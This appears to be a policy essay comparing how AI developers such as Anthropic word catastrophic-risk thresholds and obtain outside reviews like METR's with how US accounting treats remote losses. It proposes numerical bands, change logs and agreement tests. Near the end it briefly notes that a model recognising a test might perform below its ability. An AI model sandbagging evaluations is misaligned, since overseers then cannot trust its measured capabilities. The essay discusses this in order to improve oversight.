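That was not accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In METR's more accurate version, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and dropped the point from an updated version of its review.

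Following up with only these five was also a problem. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But even gentle follow-ups can correct mistakes in only one direction if they go only to people who gave worrying answers. If an employee had misread the question and ticked "unlikely", nobody would have followed up, and the mistake would have stayed in the results.

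The form's wording hinted at the expected answer. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the stricter level of safeguards at stake, and its opening line said Anthropic would use employees' answers to help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these issues minor, but they resemble the conditions in the accounting experiments on motivated reasoning, where people knew which conclusion was convenient before assessing the evidence.

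METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and more detail on how long participants had used the model. It also proposed adding an answer option closer to the rating, such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting participants enter any percentage. This "<1%" is the closest to a published number for "very low", but it comes from the reviewer and refers to the chance of an ability rather than of a catastrophe.

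A better form would still collect opinions. METR doubts, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, that people judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely used. Checking their forecasts against events would take a long time. If a group gave a "<1%" forecast for each of 100 independent events and none of them happened, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate was below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take roughly 300 such forecasts with none of the events happening.

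METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic therefore did not adequately support its rating, but nobody has shown the rating itself to be false. Similarly, an accountant could be right that a loss is remote but have nothing in her file that would convince an auditor.

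### Outside review compared with an audit

METR's role resembles an auditor's, since it examined a company's judgement about itself. The table compares an audit of a US listed company with METR's February review and the reviews Anthropic now requires under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | Financial audit | METR's review of the February section | Required review under version 3.4 |
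|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The company's audit committee | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic, with its trust's approval |
| Access | The company's books and records | Some private documents and answers to questions | The report, with only legally necessary redactions |
| Standard | Published accounting and auditing rules | METR's own grades | A list of topics, with no pass mark |
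| Publication | The opinion accompanies the accounts | Anthropic could veto it | The reviewer may publish anything except confidential information |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that Anthropic set up to help hold it to its public mission. Companies pay their own auditors, but Anthropic does not say in its policy who pays an outside reviewer. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers with close personal ties to its staff. It also wants reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on AI developers continuing to hire them.

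The biggest difference from an audit is that METR had no rule that defined "very low", whereas an auditor can object that a company's accounts break a rule. METR graded the reasoning behind each claim as "sufficient" or as having "significant" or "critical" issues, with "critical" meaning serious enough to make METR reject a key conclusion. It graded none of the survey's flaws as critical because it had outside evidence for the conclusion. Without that evidence, it would probably have graded some of them as critical, so a reader who saw only the grades could underestimate how weak the survey was.

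Anthropic could veto the whole February review, not just confidential details. METR reports that Anthropic neither blocked the review nor redacted any of it, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR was free throughout to tell the public that it was reviewing the report, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can block publication may soften its criticism, and readers cannot tell from a published review whether this happened.

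The same veto applied to METR's review of the August misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

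The terms changed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish all the evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders with deep access can report on it. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic has no veto over the team's risk analysis.

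Deeper access has not given the public much more to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Investors cannot see an auditor's working papers either, but they know which rules the auditor applied, while METR's readers have to trust its judgement without a common standard for the words it uses.

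### Who decides that a review is due

The law requires listed companies to have an annual audit. Anthropic, however, must obtain an outside review only if it concludes that a model crosses the automated research threshold and its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or trust judges the redactions in the public report significant.

The trust can also request a review at any time, but that review may be private. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report, though thezvi would have. Anthropic arranged METR's reviews even though, by Anthropic's reading of the threshold, the policy did not require them.

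That reading is open to dispute. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Axios quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

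The two positions may be compatible, because a crossing can be plausible without being likely. But if Anthropic had required a review whenever a crossing was plausible, METR's finding would have met that part of the test. Under the actual wording, whether outsiders must check Anthropic's work depends on the company's own conclusion.

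## Where does the comparison with accounting fail?

Suppose the manufacturer faces two claims. One is the former customer's lawsuit, which has a 60% chance of costing $10 million. The other is over a product that may have injured people across the country, and it has a 0.1% chance of costing $100 billion. The expected loss (probability times harm) is $6 million for the first claim and $100 million for the second. Under the US rule, the manufacturer records the first claim or at least describes it in the notes. It can leave out the second, because almost any accountant would call a 0.1% chance "remote".

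Under this rule, a company may ignore a loss that is too small to matter to investors, but it need not disclose an ordinary remote claim in the notes, however large the possible loss. This is partly reasonable, because the manufacturer will pay either nothing or $100 billion on the second claim, so an accrual of $100 million would be wrong either way. But if 1,000 companies each faced such a claim, on average one of them would lose $100 billion, and investors would have found no warning in any of the 1,000 sets of accounts.

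A company's accounts also measure only what the company could lose. If a manufacturer is worth $20 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, and the people it injured go uncompensated for most of the harm above that amount. AI frameworks concern harm to the public, most of which would never appear in a developer's accounts.

Vague likelihood words are more harmful in AI safety than in accounting because the possible outcomes are more severe, and this is particularly true of words for small probabilities. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If "very low" means a 0.01% chance, the expected harm is 100 deaths, and if it means 1%, the expected harm is 10,000. An accountant doesn't need to know which percentage a lawyer means, because the loss counts as remote either way.

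Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". According to a footnote, the company's staff debate how large the risk is and whether they can meaningfully estimate it. Anthropic had still put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4, whereas an accountant who called a loss remote would not have had to do anything more. Safety engineering is a closer model on this point. An international guide for writers of safety standards defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

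### Remote losses that companies must disclose

US accounting makes one important exception in its treatment of remote losses. A company that guarantees someone else's debt must disclose the guarantee "even though the possibility of loss may be remote". The exception also covers similar promises, such as a bank's standby letters of credit. As PwC explains, the company must state the most it could have to pay, without subtracting anything it might recover from collateral. It must also describe what would trigger payment.

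Companies also record many guarantees at fair value when they issue them. Suppose a bank guarantees a $100 million loan that has a 1% chance of default. Leaving aside interest, recoveries and the price of bearing risk, the fair value is about $1 million. The bank records roughly that amount and discloses the $100 million maximum. Accountants therefore already use something close to expected loss for these guarantees, and nobody has to decide whether the chance of default is "remote" before telling investors about them.

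The exception probably works because the contract usually states the amount and the disclosure doesn't help an opponent in court. Neither is true of most lawsuits, and the FASB had difficulty when it tried to extend disclosure to them.

### The 2008 and 2010 proposals

In June 2008, the FASB proposed that companies disclose some remote losses that could have a "severe impact". It defined a severe impact as a "significant financially disruptive effect" on a company's normal functioning. Such an effect is worse than material but need not be catastrophic. The FASB published a revised draft in July 2010. The table, based on a comparison in *Raising the Volume on the Remote* (Moss and Sachtleben, 2010), shows how each version treated remote losses other than guarantees.

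| | Existing rule | 2008 draft | 2010 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote losses to disclose | None | Those that could have a severe impact and should be resolved within about a year | Those that investors need to know about to judge the company's exposure to a severe impact |
| Figures to give | None | The amount claimed or, if there is none, the company's estimate of its maximum loss | Public figures, such as the amount claimed, and other relevant information that is not legally privileged |
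| Exemption if disclosure would harm the company's case | Not needed | Limited | None |

Neither draft changed the test for recording a loss, but both required much more information about losses that companies already had to disclose. The 2008 draft, for example, required the company's view of the most likely outcome and the assumptions behind it.

Many investors wanted the change. The CFA Institute (2008), a professional body for investment analysts, supported disclosing severe near-term losses whatever their likelihood. In its 2007 survey, members rated disclosures about lawsuits 4.0 out of 5 for importance and 3.1 for quality. The institute also opposed making a more realistic loss estimate optional, because in its experience companies given that choice don't disclose.

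A lawyer for an investor network concerned with environmental health wanted the FASB to go further and drop the one-year limit. He argued in Corporate Disclosure Alert (2008) that companies could at least describe severe, long-term risks in words. His later examples, in Corporate Disclosure Alert (2010), included the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, which raised its disclosed liability estimate from $350 million to $2 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. However, Johns-Manville had not called the loss remote, so its case is better evidence of a bad estimate than of a problem with the disclosure threshold.

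Companies and their lawyers objected strongly. SIFMA (2008), the trade association for US securities firms, said nobody can predict a lawsuit well enough for the figures to be meaningful, since two cases over the same product can end differently in two courts of the same state. It argued that a published maximum loss would seem more precise than it was, and that plaintiffs would treat it as the minimum for a settlement. It also expected shareholders to sue whenever a case cost more than the company had predicted.

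SIFMA concedes in its letter that companies' methods for sorting losses into probable, reasonably possible and remote "may not be perfectly consistent across companies", though each company is typically consistent with itself. An investor comparing two companies would need their methods to be consistent with each other.

The chair of an American Bar Association task force told the Corporate Counsel Business Journal that many companies and securities lawyers consider a remote event immaterial even if its effect would be enormous. He cited a Supreme Court test based on both the likelihood of an event and its significance. That test could equally support disclosure, because a large enough loss can outweigh a small probability.

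By October, the FASB had counted 241 letters on its 2008 draft, and 201 of them opposed it (Arnold & Porter, *FASB Issues Revised Exposure Draft on Accounting for Loss Contingencies*, 2010). Participants at a meeting the following year discussed a "sliding scale" on which companies would disclose more about larger or riskier claims as a case progressed (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2009). The 2010 draft adopted part of this idea and relied more on public facts than on predictions.

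The second draft drew more than 350 letters, and most were hostile too. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) supported the aim but called the decision about which remote losses to disclose "highly judgmental", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB Loss Disclosures Proposal Conflicts With AICPA-ABA Agreement* (2010).

On 9 July 2012, the FASB voted five to two to drop the project. Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda* reports that a majority of the board considered the existing requirements sufficient and blamed any remaining problems on poor compliance. The SEC had been checking disclosures more closely, and board members thought the disclosures had improved. The board also expected a separate, general disclosure project to deal with some of the same issues, according to Deloitte's *Disclosure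 of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012).

### What the failed reform means for AI

The FASB recognized the problem of severe but remote losses and tried to solve it with another vague phrase. An accountant would have had to judge whether a loss was remote and then whether its impact would be severe. An AI developer that replaced "significant uplift" with "severe risk" would have the same difficulty, so the AICPA committee's objection applies well to AI safety frameworks too.

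The objection that an estimate could help an opponent in court applies less to AI developers. A developer has no opponent who could use its estimate in settlement talks, at least until something has gone wrong.

It is harder to say what the defeat implies about a rule requiring companies to disclose only severe remote losses, because the FASB never proposed one. Many of the letters attacked the predictions required by the 2008 draft. The board removed most of these in 2010 and still met what its staff called "overwhelming opposition" (quoted in Reed Smith, 2012). But the second draft still required companies to publish how much they had accrued for lawsuits, which their opponents in court could also have used. Counting letters also gives most weight to the organisations that would have paid for the change. None of this tested whether investors would have made better decisions with the extra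 information. Fanning's experiment, in which prospective investors became less worried when a company added weak lawsuits to its notes, is a better reason to doubt it than the number of letters.

Later evidence casts doubt on the board's confidence in enforcement. Between 2010 and 2020, companies disclosed a shrinking share of the lawsuits they went on to lose, while the SEC sent fewer letters about legal risks. This suggests that better disclosure lasts only as long as a regulator keeps asking for it, though the decline in disclosure doesn't prove that companies broke the rule.

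### Lawsuits end, but prevented catastrophes leave no record

Most lawsuits end within a few years, and SEC staff or researchers such as Fesler and Hagler can then compare the result with what the company said.

An AI developer that calls a risk "very low" gets almost no such feedback. Suppose it gives that rating to 20 models in a row and no catastrophe follows. If each model independently had a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of this record was 82%. If each had a 0.01% chance, it was 99.8%. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence about which figure is right, although one risk is a hundred times the other. Also, if safeguards stop an attacker, the developer usually can't tell whether the attacker would otherwise have succeeded.

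This makes vague wording more harmful in AI than in accounting. An investor who follows a company long enough may learn that its "remote" lawsuits sometimes end badly, but nobody can learn from experience what a developer means by "very low". Judgements about abilities are easier to score than judgements about catastrophes, as OpenAI's further tests of Astra showed.

### Who sets the words and enforces them

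US companies share one set of definitions and can face consequences for misapplying them. Holmes and colleagues warn that a wrong decision about a loss could force a company to restate its accounts and could lead to shareholder lawsuits, SEC enforcement or criminal charges.

The SEC's case against Mylan shows how a regulator can enforce a common rule. The SEC alleged that Mylan had failed both to disclose a reasonably possible loss and to record a probable one. It also objected to the word "may" in Mylan's warning to investors that a government authority may disagree with how it classified the EpiPen for Medicaid. Officials had already told the company that the classification was wrong.

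Courts do less to settle what the words mean. In one case that SIFMA cites, shareholders sued a company for calling the outcome of a patent lawsuit uncertain, alleging that it knew it would probably lose. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the company "was not obligated to predict the outcome". The cases SIFMA cites suggest that courts can accept a vague statement as long as the facts in it are accurate, though SIFMA chose cases that supported its argument.

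AI developers write their own thresholds, interpret them and decide when to change them. The rules in California and the EU don't settle how much help to an attacker is too much. No outside body has the job of choosing between two readings of a threshold, so vague words do more harm in AI than in accounting. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and that developers' newer practices often fit poorly with established ones.

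On the other hand, a developer can fix its wording much faster than an accounting standard-setter can. Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling the pace of AI progress within weeks of readers pointing out the problem, while the FASB spent five years on its disclosure project and made no changes.

### A future event and a present ability

An accountant usually has to wait for a ruling or a settlement to learn how a lawsuit ends, but a developer can run more tests before it releases a model. Vague wording is therefore less harmful, as long as the developer runs those tests. If staff disagree about whether a model's help is "significant", better evidence may show that the help is very large or close to nothing, and then the exact meaning of the word no longer matters.

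In practice, such evidence is hard to get. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial and found no sign that its model helped people with basic biology procedures. But the trial had only eight participants, and even those without the model did surprisingly well. Anthropic took the result as a hint that a lack of hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle to novices than many people had thought, which gave the company a new reason for concern.

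A model's abilities are also less fixed than "present fact" suggests. Ziosi and colleagues note that these abilities depend on the model's instructions, its tools and the systems around it. Two evaluators could test the same model in different settings and reach different conclusions, each correct for the setting tested. They would still disagree even if they agreed on what "significantly" means, so research on how people read words would explain only part of their disagreement.

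### What secrecy protects

A company that is being sued wants to keep its estimate of the loss secret, so its outside lawyers usually decline to give auditors a prediction unless a loss is clearly "probable" or "remote". Some companies publish one total for several cases so that nobody can tell what they expect to pay in any one of them.

In AI, the dangerous information is mostly in the evidence, such as the steps of a weapon plan that a model got right. A developer could publish "we put the chance at 2%" and keep those steps secret. Publishing the number might still hurt the developer, for instance if victims of an attack later used it in court. But public safety gives developers much less reason to be vague about probabilities than legal privilege gives companies facing lawsuits.

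Vague wording is also a bigger problem for readers of AI safety frameworks, who often have little other evidence. Court filings are mostly public, so an investor who distrusts the word "remote" can read the complaint, but someone who distrusts "very low" often cannot see the tests behind it.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A company that wrongly left a $10 million loss out of its accounts can restate them. The restatement doesn't repay investors who overpaid for its shares, though some may recover money by suing. An engineered virus could spread far beyond its first victims, and no later correction could reverse the deaths.

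In AI, being too cautious is much easier to reverse than being too permissive. Researchers lost some time to the biology filters on Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic was able to loosen them later. Vague wording is therefore most harmful where it lets staff choose the reading that permits a release. It would do less harm if the framework counted doubtful cases as crossing the threshold.

### Is the comparison still useful?

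A sceptic could say that these differences leave too little of the comparison to be useful. Accountants work under a shared rule backed by auditors and regulators, and they mostly judge ordinary losses. At an AI developer, one or two executives make the final decision, so it may hardly matter that 55 auditors would have read a likelihood word differently. The deciding word in AI frameworks is often "significantly", which isn't a likelihood word.

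The sceptic is right about some uses of the comparison. Accounting research gives no guidance on how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and accounting's main rule would leave out the worst dangers. Industries that set numerical limits on deadly risks are better models for deciding how much risk to accept. We also can't apply the 13-point standard deviation from Shying's auditors to biologists judging uplift.

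But how people read likelihood words doesn't seem to depend on their profession. Weather forecasters, science students, patients and members of the public have all interpreted them differently from one another or depending on context. AI evaluators would probably do the same. Having a single decision-maker doesn't remove the problem, because she has to interpret the words her staff chose in their reports, and the public then has to interpret hers.

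Anthropic reports that some of the employees it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, even though they worked for the same company and were answering the same written question. The survey was too small to measure how common such misunderstandings are.

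## How could a threshold be written so that readers agree?

Some of the Anthropic employees in that survey misunderstood a question that already contained percentages, so numbers alone won't make readers agree. Six drafting practices could help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the table, "experiments" means researchers have measured an effect on people, "practice" means organisations have tried something similar, and "argument" means the case rests on reasoning or analogy.

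| Practice | Grade | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Put a numerical band beside each likelihood word | Experiments | Readers of climate and intelligence reports kept closer to the official meanings |
| Give each effect-size word a measurable quantity and a baseline | Practice | A few developers have published such figures |
| State a default for doubtful cases | Practice | Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards before they had proof |
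| Tell the public at a lower probability than the one for restricting a model | Argument | Accountants disclose losses that they do not record |
| Record written estimates before the release decision | Argument, with some experiments | Auditors leaned towards a view they had already heard |
| Publish a log of changes in wording | Practice | Anthropic has explained its main revisions |

The experiments all took place outside AI safety. A grade of "practice" also indicates only modest evidence, because nobody has measured whether a developer's staff agree more often after the developer adopts one of these practices.

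### Choosing the words and keeping a record

The band belongs in the sentence itself, as in "unlikely (under 10%)", because few readers look up a definition elsewhere.

Words for the size of an effect, such as "significantly," cause more trouble. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons still covered any model that could "significantly help" certain attackers. Anthropic could not apply this wording both literally and as intended. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company thought many existing models met the wording if it was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risks its policy was about.

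Readers are less likely to disagree about a threshold that states a measurable quantity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a few examples. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain cyberattacks, and an early OpenAI framework referred to a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks. A threshold can also specify a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, quotes an example in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). This older Anthropic threshold compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. The Forum concedes that developers still have to judge what "significant" means, and suggests that they try to agree on it.

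Assessors should write down a probability and a short reason before they see their colleagues' estimates or learn which answer executives want. Auditors in Wilks's study leaned towards a partner's view once they knew it, and Piercey found more bias in verbal assessments than in numerical ones. A written record also preserves everyone's first answers if someone later follows up only with the people who gave worrying ones. The reasons should be short, because auditors who had to write a quality assessment became more willing to accept their client's aggressive method.

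A change log helps outsiders see when a threshold has moved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Google's threshold for AI research. The older one gave "2x" as an example of substantial acceleration and measured it against 2020–2024, while the newer one gave no figure and referred only to "historical rates". Without a stated reason, readers can't tell whether a developer has learned something or weakened a commitment. A useful log entry would give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, and any past determination that the new wording would have changed.

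### A lower bar for telling the public

An AI framework could have separate levels for disclosure and restriction, much as accounting has for disclosure and recognition. Suppose a developer restricts a model once the chance that it has a dangerous ability reaches 10%, and publishes its estimate and reasons once the chance reaches 1%. It would release a model with a 4% chance of having the ability on the usual terms, but governments and sellers of synthetic DNA would know they might need to prepare.

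The cut-off for a notice can be lower than the cut-off for restrictions because a needless notice costs much less. Under the formula *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*), the cut-off for restrictions is 10% when the harm *M* is nine times the cost *C*. If a notice costs a hundredth as much as the restrictions and prevents a tenth as much harm, its cut-off is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1%.

Accounting also shows how a two-level rule could fail. Companies may stay silent about remote losses however large they are, so a developer should have an even lower reporting threshold, or none, for the worst outcomes. Companies that guarantee a debt must already disclose the guarantee even when a loss is remote. Too many notices could also distract readers from a serious danger. A long list of 1% dangers might draw attention away from one at 8%, much as weak lawsuits reassured prospective investors in Fanning's study.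 Nobody has tested a two-level rule on readers of AI reports.

### One threshold, rewritten

Suppose a developer promises to release a model on the usual terms if it is "unlikely to provide significant uplift" to people who want to make a biological weapon. A more exact version might read:

> People with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience have 12 weeks to complete the reference tasks. Five independent assessors each estimate the probability that access to the model, with its safety filters off, would raise the share who finish by at least 5 percentage points. The comparison is with similar people who have the internet and textbooks but no generative AI. The developer applies the stronger safeguards unless all five assessors give an estimate and the median is below 10%.

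The reference tasks would be harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. All the figures are illustrative.

| Element | What the new version fixes | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Science graduates without laboratory experience | Whether real attackers would be more skilled or determined |
| Task | A set of harmless tasks and a time limit | How well the tasks stand in for making a weapon |
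| Baseline | Internet and textbooks, no generative AI | How to keep AI-written answers out of search results |
| Size of effect | At least 5 percentage points | Whether 5 points is the right amount |
| Probability | Median estimate below 10% | How to turn mixed evidence into a percentage |
| Default | Safeguards apply in case of doubt | When an assessor may decline to give an estimate |

The effect is in percentage points because the number of extra people who succeed depends on the difference between the two success rates. If 1,000 people tried, a rise of 5 percentage points would mean 50 more successes, while a doubling could mean one more (from 0.1% to 0.2%) or 300 more (from 30% to 60%).

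The baseline leaves out generative AI so that it stays fixed as developers release new models. It should also be easier to recreate than the internet of 2021.

The 10% line is much stricter than "unlikely", which can mean a chance of up to 45% on the US intelligence scale.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how assessors might use the new version. If every size of effect had seemed equally plausible before the trial, its results for the core tasks would leave roughly a 5% chance that the models raised the completion rate by 5 points or more. An assessor who relied on this trial alone would therefore place the 2025 models below the threshold. A colleague who gave more weight to the computer tasks, in which novices with models did far better, might put the chance at 20%. Their disagreement would be about how well computer tasks predict laboratory work, and further experiments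 could help settle it.

### Testing whether readers agree

A developer could find out whether new wording works before adopting it:

1. An outside organiser collects the evidence files from past determinations and removes the names of the developer and the model, along with the verdict.
2. The organiser recruits assessors who have relevant expertise and no stake in the result, and randomly gives half of them the old wording and half the new.
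3. Each assessor works alone and records a verdict, a probability and the reason for the verdict.
4. The organiser compares how often assessors agree under each wording.

Assessors' probabilities help show why they disagree. If two assessors both put the chance of significant uplift at 15% but reach opposite verdicts, they differ over how much doubt the rule allows. If one says 5% and the other 60%, they may disagree about the evidence or about what "significant" means, and their written reasons should show which.

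A single file shows only how a group splits. With a set of files, the organiser can calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In this invented example, two assessors judge 40 files under the old wording:

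| | Second assessor: crossed | Second assessor: not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: crossed | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| First assessor: not crossed | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The two assessors agree on 30 of the 40 files, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. The first assessor says "crossed" for 40% of the files and the second for 35%. By chance they would both say "crossed" for 0.40 × 0.35, or 14%, and both say "not crossed" for 0.60 × 0.65, or 39%, so *p*ₑ is 0.53. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.47. If the new wording led them to agree on 36 files, and each still said "crossed" for the same percentage of files, kappa would rise to 0.79.

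With only forty files and two assessors, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.47 runs from about 0.18 to 0.75, which is too wide for a firm conclusion. Kappa also depends on which files are chosen. Suppose nearly all the models are far below the threshold, and each assessor says "crossed" for two files, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the files, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The organiser should therefore include many borderline cases and report percentage agreement alongside kappa.

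High agreement doesn't make a threshold good. Assessors would agree perfectly on a rule that no model ever crosses.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of an AI safety framework. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents, comes closest. Three judges rated the same software projects, and the paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. Alpha was 0.84 for whether an agent's runs have limits, but only 0.37 for whether the agent keeps untrusted input separate, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.64. Since the same judges can apparently agree well on one item and poorly on another, a reading test should cover each threshold separately.

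Stelling and colleagues also had several people score 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They concede that reasonable evaluators might disagree, particularly where the language is ambiguous. But the evaluators discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so the published scores can't show how much they disagreed at first.

### Limits on the risk itself

The rewritten threshold still describes what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a limit might allow a model to add at most a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate.

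Older industries have limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that the chance of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why AI developers have not followed aviation regulators. Those regulators have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI has little history and may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how people use it. Society would also have to agree on how much risk to accept. The Forum therefore considers capability thresholds a workable compromise until someone develops reliable methods for estimating risk.

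The Forum's members would have to obey any limit, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but independent researchers describe similar difficulties. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the usual engineering methods assume that people can list the possible failures in advance. Suppose a limit allowed a model to add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. If one expert estimated the increase at 0.001 points and another at 0.1, they would disagree about whether the model exceeded the limit, even though the limit itself was clear.

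Stelling and colleagues found no framework that expressed acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. The company xAI gave a severity figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no probability. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

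Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common numerical thresholds for three dangers and got furthest with cyberattacks. They estimated that unrestricted public access to the strongest models would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm, far above the $1 billion reference point they took from California's law. Their estimate scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, but even at the low end the added harm would be about $14 billion. However, they did not subtract the help that AI gives defenders, and they guessed how much each safeguard reduces the harm.

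They could not produce a usable number for biological weapons, because it would depend on the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, and nobody can observe any of these for sophisticated modern attacks. They could only describe a future threshold, which a model would cross if, for instance, it doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The increase would have to come mainly from the hardest stages, such as acquiring and delivering the agent, and nobody has yet produced estimates for those stages.

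One proposed threshold for automated AI research is based on speed instead of harm. Progress would have to be at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk estimates to help decide where to set a capability threshold, and basing the release decision on other evidence. That is probably the best use of such estimates for now, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three could still show that a threshold is far too lax.

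### Warning levels below the threshold

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out an imbalance in thresholds that describe a complete weapon. A developer needs evidence about the whole process to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Even honest staff will therefore tend towards "not crossed". Anthropic reached that verdict for Mythos 5 and added safeguards anyway, although it was not required to.

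The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels below them. Each warning level would be based on something a developer can measure, such as how long volunteers take to finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit to the levels in advance, and staff who wanted to ignore a warning would have to justify doing so. The writer does not claim to have the expertise to set the levels.

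Anthropic's past trials show how a warning level might work. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. A warning level of 1.5 would have required more testing after the first result. But the trials were small, and Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. To avoid reacting to noise, a developer could keep a warning in force until a larger trial showed it was no longer justified.

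Each level adds another boundary that readers can disagree about, but those disagreements would matter less if crossing a warning level led only to more tests and a public notice.

### Objections to exact wording

Anyone who applies the word "unlikely" has to draw a line somewhere, and colleagues can't see where. A 10% threshold makes that line visible, though it seems to require assessors to tell 9% from 11%, which nobody can do reliably for a biological attack. The developer can show how rough the estimates are by publishing all five estimates instead of just the median. False precision is a more serious problem for numerical limits on risk, because small differences in several guesses multiply.

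Exact rules are easier to game. A developer could choose easy reference tasks, so that the comparison group did well without the model, or recruit optimistic assessors. A model that recognises a test might also perform below its ability. Outsiders should therefore choose the tasks and the assessors. Because the rewritten threshold depends on a probability rather than a test score, assessors can also take suspicious results into account. This makes their decisions somewhat less consistent, since people agree more readily on a score than on what it implies.

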